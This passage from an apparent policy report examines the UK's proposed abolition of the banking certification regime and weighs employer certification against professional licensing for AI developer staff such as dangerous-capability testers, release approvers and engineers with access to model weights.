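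Half the firms in the PRA's survey thought the regime as a whole had made the industry more risk-averse. That is a drawback if it stops banks from making sensible loans, but a rule for people who decide whether to release dangerous AI models may be intended to make them a little more cautious.

### Why most respondents wanted it out of the law

HM Treasury received 83 responses to its 2023 call for evidence, and over two-thirds of respondents said the regime had achieved its aims. The FCA (2025) reported similar support among respondents to a paper it had published with the PRA. But the benefits that respondents described to HM Treasury, such as clearer responsibilities and better handovers between executives, come mainly from the rules on senior managers. Almost a quarter complained about the burden of certification. Some wanted certificates to last three years, or people to be reassessed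 only when their jobs changed.

The next consultation closed in October 2025 with 58 responses. HM Treasury reported that a "significant majority" favoured removing the tier from the statute. Firms with many certified staff said that thousands of individual assessments took up the time of personnel departments, compliance teams and line managers. Several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what they had already recorded elsewhere.

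A small minority disagreed, arguing that certification makes staff below senior management feel answerable for their work and that standards would diverge without a legal duty, particularly at smaller firms. Most of them didn't propose a detailed alternative.

Almost all of the 54 organisations that HM Treasury names as respondents are firms that have to comply with the regime or trade bodies that represent them. One, the Financial Services Consumer Panel, represents consumers, and none is a trade union. Some individuals and a few professional bodies also replied. The professional bodies award qualifications, so they may gain if employers rely on these more. The firms have an interest in the outcome but may still be right, because they know best how long an assessment takes and whether anybody reads the result. However, they have less reason to count the customer losses that certification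 prevents.

The two surveys also had different questions. In 2020 a supervisor asked firms whether its rules worked. In 2025 the government, which had set a target of halving the regime's burden, asked them whether it should remove one of their costs. A firm could honestly say yes to both if it thought certification improved behaviour a little but cost more than the improvement was worth. Neither survey measured the benefit, so neither shows whether the firm would be right.

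Critics objected mostly to the certificate and the yearly cycle, and much less to checking people at all. Several firms told HM Treasury that they saw little risk in repeal because other rules would still require them to employ suitable staff. Respondents also broadly supported rules aimed at high-risk roles, such as client-facing ones. A scheme for testers, release approvers and engineers with access to model weights would be closer to those targeted rules than to the present certification tier.

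### Refusals, warnings and fines

It would be more useful to know whether certification kept unfit people out of risky jobs, but neither the PRA's evaluation nor HM Treasury's two papers give the number of certificates that firms refused or compare misconduct before and after 2016. They do contain some related figures.

Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the Conduct Rules. In the four and a half years or so to October 2020, the PRA received 104 such notifications about certified staff, roughly 23 a year, and 16 about senior managers. It called these numbers modest but said it was hard to know what number would be right. Staff may have behaved well, or firms may have dealt with problems quietly. Some firms weren't sure how serious a breach had to be before they reported it.

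Enforcement figures are low too. From March 2016 to September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years of SMCR* (2020) takes these figures from a freedom of information request by the consultancy Bovill and compares them with almost 50,000 regulated firms, but about 48,000 of those firms had joined the regime only in December 2019. The fine was presumably the one that Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, received in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He was a senior manager, so his case is not evidence about certification.

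Several respondents in 2023 worried that the small number of enforcement cases would weaken the deterrent. Little had changed by May 2026. Mondaq reports that regulators had never brought a case under their power to penalise a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, and that action against individuals generally had not noticeably risen.

Certification is supposed to work earlier than enforcement. If a bank turns down a dishonest trader, there is no misconduct to investigate. Counting refusals can also understate its effect, as the approval of senior managers shows. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications, and firms withdrew 98. By then it had never formally rejected one. Firms probably withdrew some of the 98 because they expected them to fail, so a count of rejections would miss candidates the check had stopped. A bank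 can just as easily drop a candidate or move an employee to another job before it has to refuse a certificate.

The regime covered banks before insurers and other firms, so a better study could compare how misconduct changed in the two groups between 2016 and 2018. The PRA didn't attempt this, and it would be difficult. The current duty to report disciplinary action began with the regime, so the records don't go back far enough, and banks were also adjusting to new rules on pay. The PRA did find nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that had led firms to cut somebody's bonus, but it couldn't tell whether the regime had made such cuts more common.

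An AI developer could plan the comparison in advance. Suppose it certified 20 of its 40 testers, chosen at random, in January and the other 20 in July. In between, it could plant the same fault in every tester's set-up and count how many in each group found it. If 16 certified testers and 12 uncertified ones did, the difference could easily be luck, so the company would need to plant several faults for each person. This would show whether preparing for the certificate made testers more careful, but not whether certification prevents the theft of model weights, because thefts are too rare to compare.

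### What would replace the certificate

The FCA's October 2026 proposals would end certification, the compulsory references for certified staff, and the public directory of those staff. According to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026), the FCA considers Firm Checker, a newer tool for consumers, more useful than the directory.

The FCA doesn't plan a replacement. It would rely on existing rules that require firms to employ people with the right skills, on the Conduct Rules, and on the qualifications that mortgage and investment advisers need (Macfarlanes, *SMCR Reform*, 2026). The PRA would add its remaining duty on repute and integrity to its existing rule on competent employees, and would keep three Conduct Rules for material risk takers and some other staff.

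The FCA puts the yearly cost of the whole regime at £434.5 million and expects its proposals to cut that by about 53%, or £230 million. The £133 million from ending certification is the largest saving with a published estimate, according to Katten. Together, the proposals would save firms around £2 billion over ten years, according to the National Law Review.

Katten describes the regulators' aim as removing requirements "where the evidence does not show that the benefits outweigh the costs". Under that test, missing evidence counts against a rule. This is reasonable for a requirement that has been in force for ten years, but it does not show that the requirement failed. No new AI scheme could pass the test, because nobody can measure a scheme's benefits before trying it.

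According to Macfarlanes, the FCA accepts that its plan could introduce risk and is asking whether to keep some certified functions and some references. Firms and others have until 22 January 2027 to reply. Smaller reforms have had little time to work. The rule ending duplicate certificates for overlapping functions took effect on 10 July 2026, according to BVRLA's *FCA confirms SM&CR Certification Regime update* (2026), about three months before the regulators proposed abolition. But most supporters of reform had told HM Treasury that minor changes wouldn't reduce the burden much.

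If the regulators abolish the tier, it may be hard to tell whether conduct gets worse. For most staff below senior managers, firms would have to report a breach of the Conduct Rules to the FCA only if it led to a final written warning or dismissal, and could take up to 14 months to do so. The PRA would still expect firms to report suspensions and pay cuts within seven business days. The FCA's new threshold would probably reduce the number of reported breaches even if behaviour stayed the same.

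None of this can happen without the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords in May 2026. Peers finished its committee stage on 8 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The list of papers on UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) indicates that by 27 November the Bill had moved to the House of Commons, where members were proposing amendments for its committee stage. HM Treasury has promised to time the repeal to leave no gap before any replacement rules start.

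The rest of the regime would remain and expand to more firms. Lewis Silkin's *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026) calls the plan "a recalibration rather than a retreat from individual accountability" and lists cryptoasset firms among those expected to join. If the proposals go through in time, those firms will join a regime without certificates.

The regulators would also continue to vet the executive in charge of a large firm's operations and technology before she starts work, although they would drop that check for several other senior posts. They would keep it because of the risk from AI and cyber incidents, and plan to reconsider it after two years. They would still remove the yearly checks on the staff below her.

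### What the abolition means for AI

Anyone who wants to copy banking's certification system should worry about the complaint that certificates become paperwork. Having fewer staff doesn't prevent this, and in 2023 some respondents said yearly certification was especially hard for small firms with no compliance department. A frontier developer has more money than a small building society, but its managers are just as likely to copy last year's assessment if they see no use for certification.

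Certification could also duplicate existing checks. A developer may already vet new staff, hold yearly appraisals and review who can read its model weights. A certificate that only repeated the results of those checks would add little beyond a signature. Banks complained about this kind of duplication because the rules on pay and training already covered many of the same people.

After ten years, British regulators still lacked outcome data and convincing evidence that certification was worth its cost, even though they could inspect firms' files and compare thousands of firms. An AI regulator may find such evidence harder to gather, because it would have only a handful of companies to study and less experience of supervising them.

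Much of the burden in banking came from the number of people in the certification tier. The hypothetical developer has 165 people to certify, while the banking tier covers about 840 times as many across the industry. Someone senior at the developer can read the evidence about each person, but a bank that must assess several thousand people has to rely mostly on forms. The developer would lose this advantage if legislators kept adding roles. About a third of respondents in 2023 thought legislators had done this with the UK regime.

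The strongest reason not to treat the abolition as a precedent is that banks would still have other rules to follow. Without certificates, a bank would still have to employ competent people, its traders would have to follow the Conduct Rules, and its supervisor could ask how it chose its staff. Most AI developers have no comparable duties to a regulator. If legislators decided against certification for AI and did nothing else, the companies would keep almost complete control over who may hold these jobs.

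That supports having some rule, but not necessarily certificates. Legislators could instead copy the PRA's duty to take reasonable steps, which would cost less and let developers comply in whatever way suited their work. But they would give up the certificate's expiry date and the signed decision about a named person.

Whether that loss matters depends on the inspector. The PRA has supervised banks for years and can judge whether a firm's steps were reasonable. A new AI inspectorate would find it easier to count expired certificates. If it had few staff, it might not read the evidence behind the certificates, and developers would then learn to produce neat files.

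The possible harm also differs. The hypothetical developer would spend about £444,000 a year on certification. If the worst accident would cost the public £1 billion, the scheme would pay for itself by preventing one such accident every 2,250 years. No study could detect an effect that small, so the lack of proof that certification works matters less than it does in banking, where misconduct is common enough to measure. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any precaution, so the developer should also ask whether spending the £444,000 on better access controls would prevent more harm.

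References may be the part of the banking system most worth keeping. In the PRA's survey, 85% of firms said the references they received were mostly or always good enough to help them judge a person's fitness. But firms told the PRA they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in their reference, and the PRA wondered whether some references had become needlessly punitive. An AI law could require references without requiring yearly certificates, provided employees had a quick way to appeal.

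## How certification would relate to licensing AI engineers

A professional licence is permission to practise that a state or professional body gives to a person. A doctor keeps her licence when she changes hospitals, while an employer's certificate ends with the job. Lawyers, engineers and computing bodies have proposed licences for people who build AI. If a legislature adopted such a proposal, developers would need to know whether certifying licensed staff still served any purpose.

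### Licensing companies or people

Most proposals for "AI licensing" would license companies or models. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency to license work on models above a certain level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a similar scheme that September. Under such a plan, a company that broke the rules could lose its permission to train models, but its engineers could still take the same jobs at a rival.

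California has also focused on systems. Its SB 813 sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

A company licence suits decisions that no single employee controls, such as how much to spend on security, while a personal licence suits work in which the public relies on one person's skill or honesty. Medicine uses both, since hospitals and surgeons each need permission to treat patients.

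Some supporters of personal licences also hope to weaken the largest companies. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that licensing companies or models pushes talent towards the big developers. An engineer with her own licence could leave, start a firm and show investors proof of her ability. This is plausible for a firm that builds medical software on someone else's model, but a new frontier developer needs far more money for computers than a licence would help it raise.

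### Sharma's plan for a licensed profession

Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She would require a licence to build commercial AI products. Universities would have to teach safety, security and ethics as part of an AI degree, which few do now. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would decide who could enter the profession and what counted as AI engineering.

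The profession would write its own technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for them is the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare. Anyone could complain about an engineer, and a tribunal could fine her, order more training or revoke her licence.

People harmed by badly built AI could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with her. Courts would judge her by customary care, which is what other experts say respectable practitioners do. She would not be liable if she followed an accepted practice, even one that only a minority of experts favoured. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

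A licence would give engineers a reason to refuse orders. A hospital can't tell a doctor to see twice as many patients if the patients' care would suffer, because the doctor would be committing malpractice. In Sharma's example, if the profession banned the publication of highly capable models, Meta couldn't make its engineers publish one. But people disagree about whether companies should publish such models, and a professional body would be deciding this question of public policy for everybody without a vote.

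Sharma's plan would put the most pressure on release approvers. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The engineer in charge argued that others had been responsible for the faulty part, but a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal is on a design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product, making that person responsible for everything from the choice of data to the last safety test. But the approver would have no agreed specification to check the model against.

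Sharma's plan could let testers and many engineers with access to model weights at frontier developers work without a licence, unless the board defined the profession broadly. She exempts engineers in research laboratories because they aren't building systems for public use, and she lets the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. But dangerous capability tests often involve unreleased models, and a thief may prefer to steal an unreleased model.

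Other writers have made similar proposals in less detail. An article in the Law Gazette calls for "a code for coders" and notes that the debate about regulating AI has tended to focus on countries and companies.

### What engineering and computing bodies want

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, comes closest to supporting Sharma. In 2023 it adopted a position on people who "design, develop, or oversee" AI systems that directly affect public safety (NSPE, 2023). The current version also covers people who deploy these systems, and holds that everyone it covers should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

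NSPE has also described a role similar to a release approver. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, that AI projects should involve a licensed engineer or "duly certified" person with authority to approve or reject a project's methods. "Duly certified" could include someone with a certificate instead of a license, although, judging by its wording, NSPE does not seem to have meant a certificate that a developer issues to its own staff.

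The licensing rule for ordinary engineering would be hard to apply to release approvers. It requires a licensed engineer to be in "responsible charge", which means taking part from conception to completion and making or supervising the engineering decisions. Someone who receives a finished file ten days before the launch wouldn't qualify. An approver who joined the project at the start would know the model much better but would also be judging her own work. The pharmaceutical Qualified Person, who may rely on a quality system that other people run, is a better match.

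In Britain, BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, wants every technologist in a high-stakes AI role to have a licence based on independent ethical standards, according to UKAuthority. "We have a register of doctors who can be struck off," Rashik Parmar, then chief executive of BCS, told Tech Monitor. The BCS report on the subject followed the Post Office scandal, in which sub-postmasters went to prison because of faulty accounting software.

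BCS later commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,202 British adults, in which 82% agreed that people in high-impact AI roles should have to be chartered or professionally registered. This shows the idea is popular, but it is easy to support a register when nobody mentions what it costs or who would fail to qualify. BCS already runs professional registration and would gain members if it became compulsory, just as NSPE's members would gain work.

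Two other large societies rely on voluntary schemes. IEEE, an international engineering society, offers certification in AI ethics for individuals and products. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a code of ethics under which members should work only in areas where they are competent. The ACM's heaviest penalty is expulsion, and an expelled member could carry on working.

### Registers of AI auditors

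Governments have started with people who check AI for others. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposes a profession of AI assurance, which checks whether AI systems are safe and perform as their makers claim. Officials also considered certifying assurance methods or accrediting assurance firms, but thought the market wasn't mature enough for either.

The government was also cautious about licensing. It thought setting up a regulated professional body straight away "may be premature", and suggested starting with auditors, whose work is better established than other work in the field. In June 2026 it launched a consortium, led by BCS, to develop a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a registration process in its first year. techUK's *One year on* reports that work on the code and framework was under way a year after the government published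 its plan.

The consortium will also consider assurance inside companies, so a frontier developer's testers might one day join its register, but an engineer who moves model weights between data centres would have no reason to join it.

California has gone further by making registration compulsory. From 1 January 2029, anyone who conducts or sells a covered AI audit there must register first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It applies to auditors who assess AI on behalf of a third party, so it appears to exclude a developer's own testers. It might cover an outside evaluator who checks whether a developer has followed its published safety framework.

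This register is much weaker than a licence. Applicants take no exam. They describe their services and procedures, list any certifications they hold, and pay a fee. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. A company can register as an auditor, and the staff it assigns to an audit need only have the necessary skills "collectively", much like evaluation teams under the EU's Code of Practice. A person with no qualifications can therefore take part in an audit.

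The law is stricter about independence. An auditor may not assess her own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months. An auditor also can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have barred her from accepting a job there for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that restriction. Because there are so few frontier developers, an auditor who hopes to join one may be reluctant to offend it.

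The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and competence. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them, so legislators don't need to create a new disciplinary system. But an accountancy exam doesn't show that somebody understands AI, so the arrangement depends on accountants turning down audits they aren't competent to do.

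Even this light scheme worried some in the industry. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, noted that the field was still developing and that audits were expensive.

### The software exam that 81 people took

Schneier points out in *Licensing AI Engineers* that people have argued about licensing software engineers for decades. Texas tried it first, in June 1998, when its engineering board recognised software engineering as a licensable field and let very experienced engineers apply without sitting the usual exams.

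The ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. It also feared that the public would take a licence as a guarantee of competence that nobody yet knew how to give. In 2000 the ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing.

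The National Society of Professional Engineers, two IEEE bodies and the Texas engineering board supported a national licensing exam for software engineers and worked on it. Ten state licensing boards wrote letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams for the American states, first offered the exam in 2013.

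Only 81 people took the software exam in its first five sittings, an average of 16 per sitting. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board decided to end the software exam after April 2019. In April 2017 the exam had 15 first-time candidates, fewer than other small fields such as naval architecture and marine engineering (55) and chemical engineering (317), according to NSPE (2018).

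Tim Miller, the NCEES official in charge of exams, gave NSPE two reasons: few software graduates took the general engineering exam that comes first, so few were likely to reach the second, and people had little reason to get a licence for software work if the state boards didn't regulate it. Many states, including Texas, also exempt engineers from licensing if they design products for their employer, so a programmer at a large software company could spend her whole career there without needing a licence.

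A frontier developer's staff work on its own products, so the same exemption would apply to them, and a voluntary licence would probably attract as few of them as the software exam did. To cover them, a legislature would have to require the licence and remove the exemption. It would also have to let candidates skip the general engineering exam, because many AI researchers studied mathematics, physics or computer science.

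A compulsory exam could still have too few candidates. Suppose ten companies the size of the hypothetical developer each replaced 15% of their staff in the three roles every year. Together, they would need 60 new testers, 180 new engineers with access to model weights, and 22 or 23 new release approvers a year. Over two years, a yearly exam for approvers would attract about 45 people in total, which is below the NCEES threshold, and fewer if some had already passed while working for a rival. There would be enough testers, but only if the companies all accepted the same exam.

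### How a certificate differs from a licence

The table compares a certificate on the banking model with a typical professional licence.

| | Employer's certificate | Professional licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The employer | A state or professional board |
| What the person proves | Honesty, competence and financial soundness for one job | A general level of skill, through education, exams and experience, and usually good character |
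| Whether it moves between employers | No, the new employer assesses the person again | Yes, though often only within one state or country |
| Who disciplines | The employer, and in banking also the regulator | The board, usually after a hearing |
| Who is owed a duty | Mainly the employer, with some duties to customers and regulators | Clients and the public |
| How fast standards can change | Within days for the employer's own tests | Often years |

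The last row matters a great deal in AI because developers release several generations of models in the time it can take to prepare a licensing exam. After NCEES approved the software exam, it expected to need another two and a half to three years to prepare it, starting with a study of what software engineers do at work.

Licensing boards are also slow to discipline engineers. The Hyatt Regency walkways collapsed in July 1981, and Missouri did not revoke the licences of two of the engineers until 1986. An employer can suspend someone the same day but, unlike a licensing board, may have a commercial reason not to.

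### Aircraft engineers and reactor operators

Aviation uses both certification and licensing. Under the EU's Regulation 1321/2014, a national authority licenses the engineers who release aircraft after maintenance. A candidate must pass exams in subjects such as aerodynamics and electronics. She also needs practical experience, up to five years depending on her training. For large aircraft, she also needs a rating for the particular type. The licence lasts five years and she can renew it.

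A licensed aircraft maintenance engineer can't sign off maintenance on an airliner with her licence alone. The maintenance company that employs her must assess her competence and give her a written authorisation that lists what she may certify. She needs at least six months of relevant experience in every two-year period, and the company has to keep her training up to date. She keeps her licence if the company withdraws the authorisation or if she moves to another company, but she needs a new authorisation from the new employer.

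By signing, she confirms that staff have properly completed the work the operator ordered and that she knows of nothing that would endanger the flight, but not that the aircraft is safe in every respect.

Operators of American nuclear reactors also need approval from both the government and their employer, but their licences are much less portable. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each operator for a particular plant. An applicant's employer must first confirm that she has finished the training and is needed in the job. She then takes a written exam and an operating test, part of it on a control-room simulator.

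Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires operators to requalify continually, with an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. To keep her licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. The licence expires after six years, or as soon as she leaves her job at the plant or her employer decides she no longer needs it.

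The reactor licence is good evidence that an operator can run the equipment she currently works on. But her employer can end the licence by moving her to another job, so it gives her little protection in a dispute with her managers. An aircraft engineer has more protection because no employer can cancel her licence.

### What a licence would add in each AI role

Dangerous-capability testers could most easily use the aviation model. An outside body would examine them on the skills they all need, such as isolating a test, keeping records and drawing honest conclusions from a few runs. The employer would then authorise each tester for certain kinds of test, much as an aircraft engineer needs a rating for each type of large aircraft.

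Dividing the testing between a licensing exam and the employer would help with knowledge that goes out of date. The arithmetic showing how little 20 failed runs prove will be the same in ten years, so a licensing exam can safely include it. The best way to monitor an AI agent may change within months, so the employer can test that itself.

A licence would also spare testers repeated exams. A tester employed by a contractor may work for several developers in a year, and each could accept her licence as evidence of basic competence and check only the skills specific to its own models. If a developer refused to certify her after she reported an unwelcome result, she would have independent proof of her skill to show an outside evaluator, though a bad reference could still harm her.

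The main benefit of licensing release approvers would be that they would owe a duty to the public. An approver whose boss told her to sign a false statement could reply that she would lose her licence and, with it, her career. Under certification alone, her boss also controls whether she is allowed to do the job.

The licence wouldn't need its own exam, because too few approvers would take it. The law could require a tester's licence or equivalent experience, put approvers on a register with a code of conduct, and leave each company to teach them its own release policy. It should also have approvers make a limited statement, as aviation engineers do. An approver would confirm only that the required tests cover the right version and that she knows of no unresolved fault above the company's limit, since she can't truthfully confirm that the model is safe.

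A licence would add the least for engineers with access to model weights, because trust matters more than skill in their work. An employer can better judge whether an engineer is trustworthy now than an exam board that saw him four years ago.

A list of barred people would be more useful for this role. The FCA can ban people from working in finance even if they never needed its approval. An AI authority could have a similar power to bar anyone who had stolen weights or helped steal them, after a fair hearing, and developers would check the list before granting access. The list would burden only the people on it, but it would do nothing about a first offence.

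### Objections to licensing

Critics of licensing argue that it keeps capable people out of work and raises prices without improving quality. Good evidence supports the first claim. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared neighbouring areas on either side of American state borders and estimated that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%. If a licence had the same effect on the hypothetical developer's 40 testers, the developer would have between 29 and 33. It could probably fill the gap by raising pay, but mostly with testers from smaller evaluators.

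The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing reviewed 12 studies and found that stricter rules were associated with better quality in only two. In a study of an online marketplace for home repairs, Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that stricter licensing reduced competition and raised prices but did not improve customer satisfaction. By contrast, Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that American licensing requirements for midwives introduced between 1900 and 1940 reduced maternal deaths by around 7%.

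Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is more like delivering a baby in 1920 than repairing a kitchen tap. A householder can see whether the tap still drips, but the public can't tell that someone ran a test badly until an accident happens. Midwives could also learn specific habits that saved lives, such as washing their hands, and testers could learn to check a network connection. The comparison is limited because researchers could count mothers' deaths, while AI disasters are expected to be too rare to show whether licensed testers prevent them.

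Sharma replies that the critics' evidence is too thin to justify abolishing licences, and that even the critics accept licensing where customers can't judge quality for themselves. Both points are fair, but they are arguments for keeping existing licences. Anyone proposing a new one still has to show that it would do some good.

Established companies might also control the licensing board. They could set requirements that only their own staff could easily meet, such as three years' work on a frontier model. Sharma proposes limiting this risk by appointing equal numbers of practising and non-practising AI engineers to the board, but most people who understand frontier models have worked for a few developers, and many hold shares in them.

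Sharma also relies on antitrust law, which forbids competitors from shutting out rivals. In 2015 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission act against North Carolina's state dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, for telling other businesses to stop whitening teeth. But Sharma wants a federal board, and federal agencies are generally exempt from antitrust law, so Congress would have to write equivalent protection into the statute that created the board.

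The ACM's old objection, that the field doesn't know enough, is at least as strong for AI. Bryan Choi, a law professor who has written about malpractice by AI engineers, doubts that courts should hold engineers to a professional standard when the engineers haven't agreed on one. Sharma replies that professions mature by having to agree on standards. Medicine and accounting began licensing people long before they had settled their methods.

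But customary care could protect bad practices in the meantime. In ordinary negligence cases, a court may decide that a whole industry is careless. An American appeals court did so in 1932, when it held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs had none. Under Sharma's standard, a tester who gave an agent open internet access in early 2026 could have called experts to testify that this was common practice, and would probably have won.

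Personal liability also works badly for large disasters. If an accident cost the public £1 billion and the engineer's insurance covered £10 million, the victims would recover 1% of their losses from the policy. Raising the damages wouldn't make her more careful, since she would already be bankrupt, but it might make approvers refuse sensible releases or lead good testers to choose other jobs. It would be better to make the company liable for the harm and let the board discipline individuals who were dishonest or reckless.

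Finally, a developer could move the licensed work to a country with no such rule. The EU addresses this problem in aviation by requiring a proper release after maintenance for aircraft on its registers, even when the work is done abroad, and by approving foreign repair companies to do it. A country could likewise refuse to let a developer sell a model there unless licensed people, wherever they lived, had tested and approved it. That would work for a large market such as the United States or the EU, but it wouldn't cover a model that the developer kept for its own use in another country.
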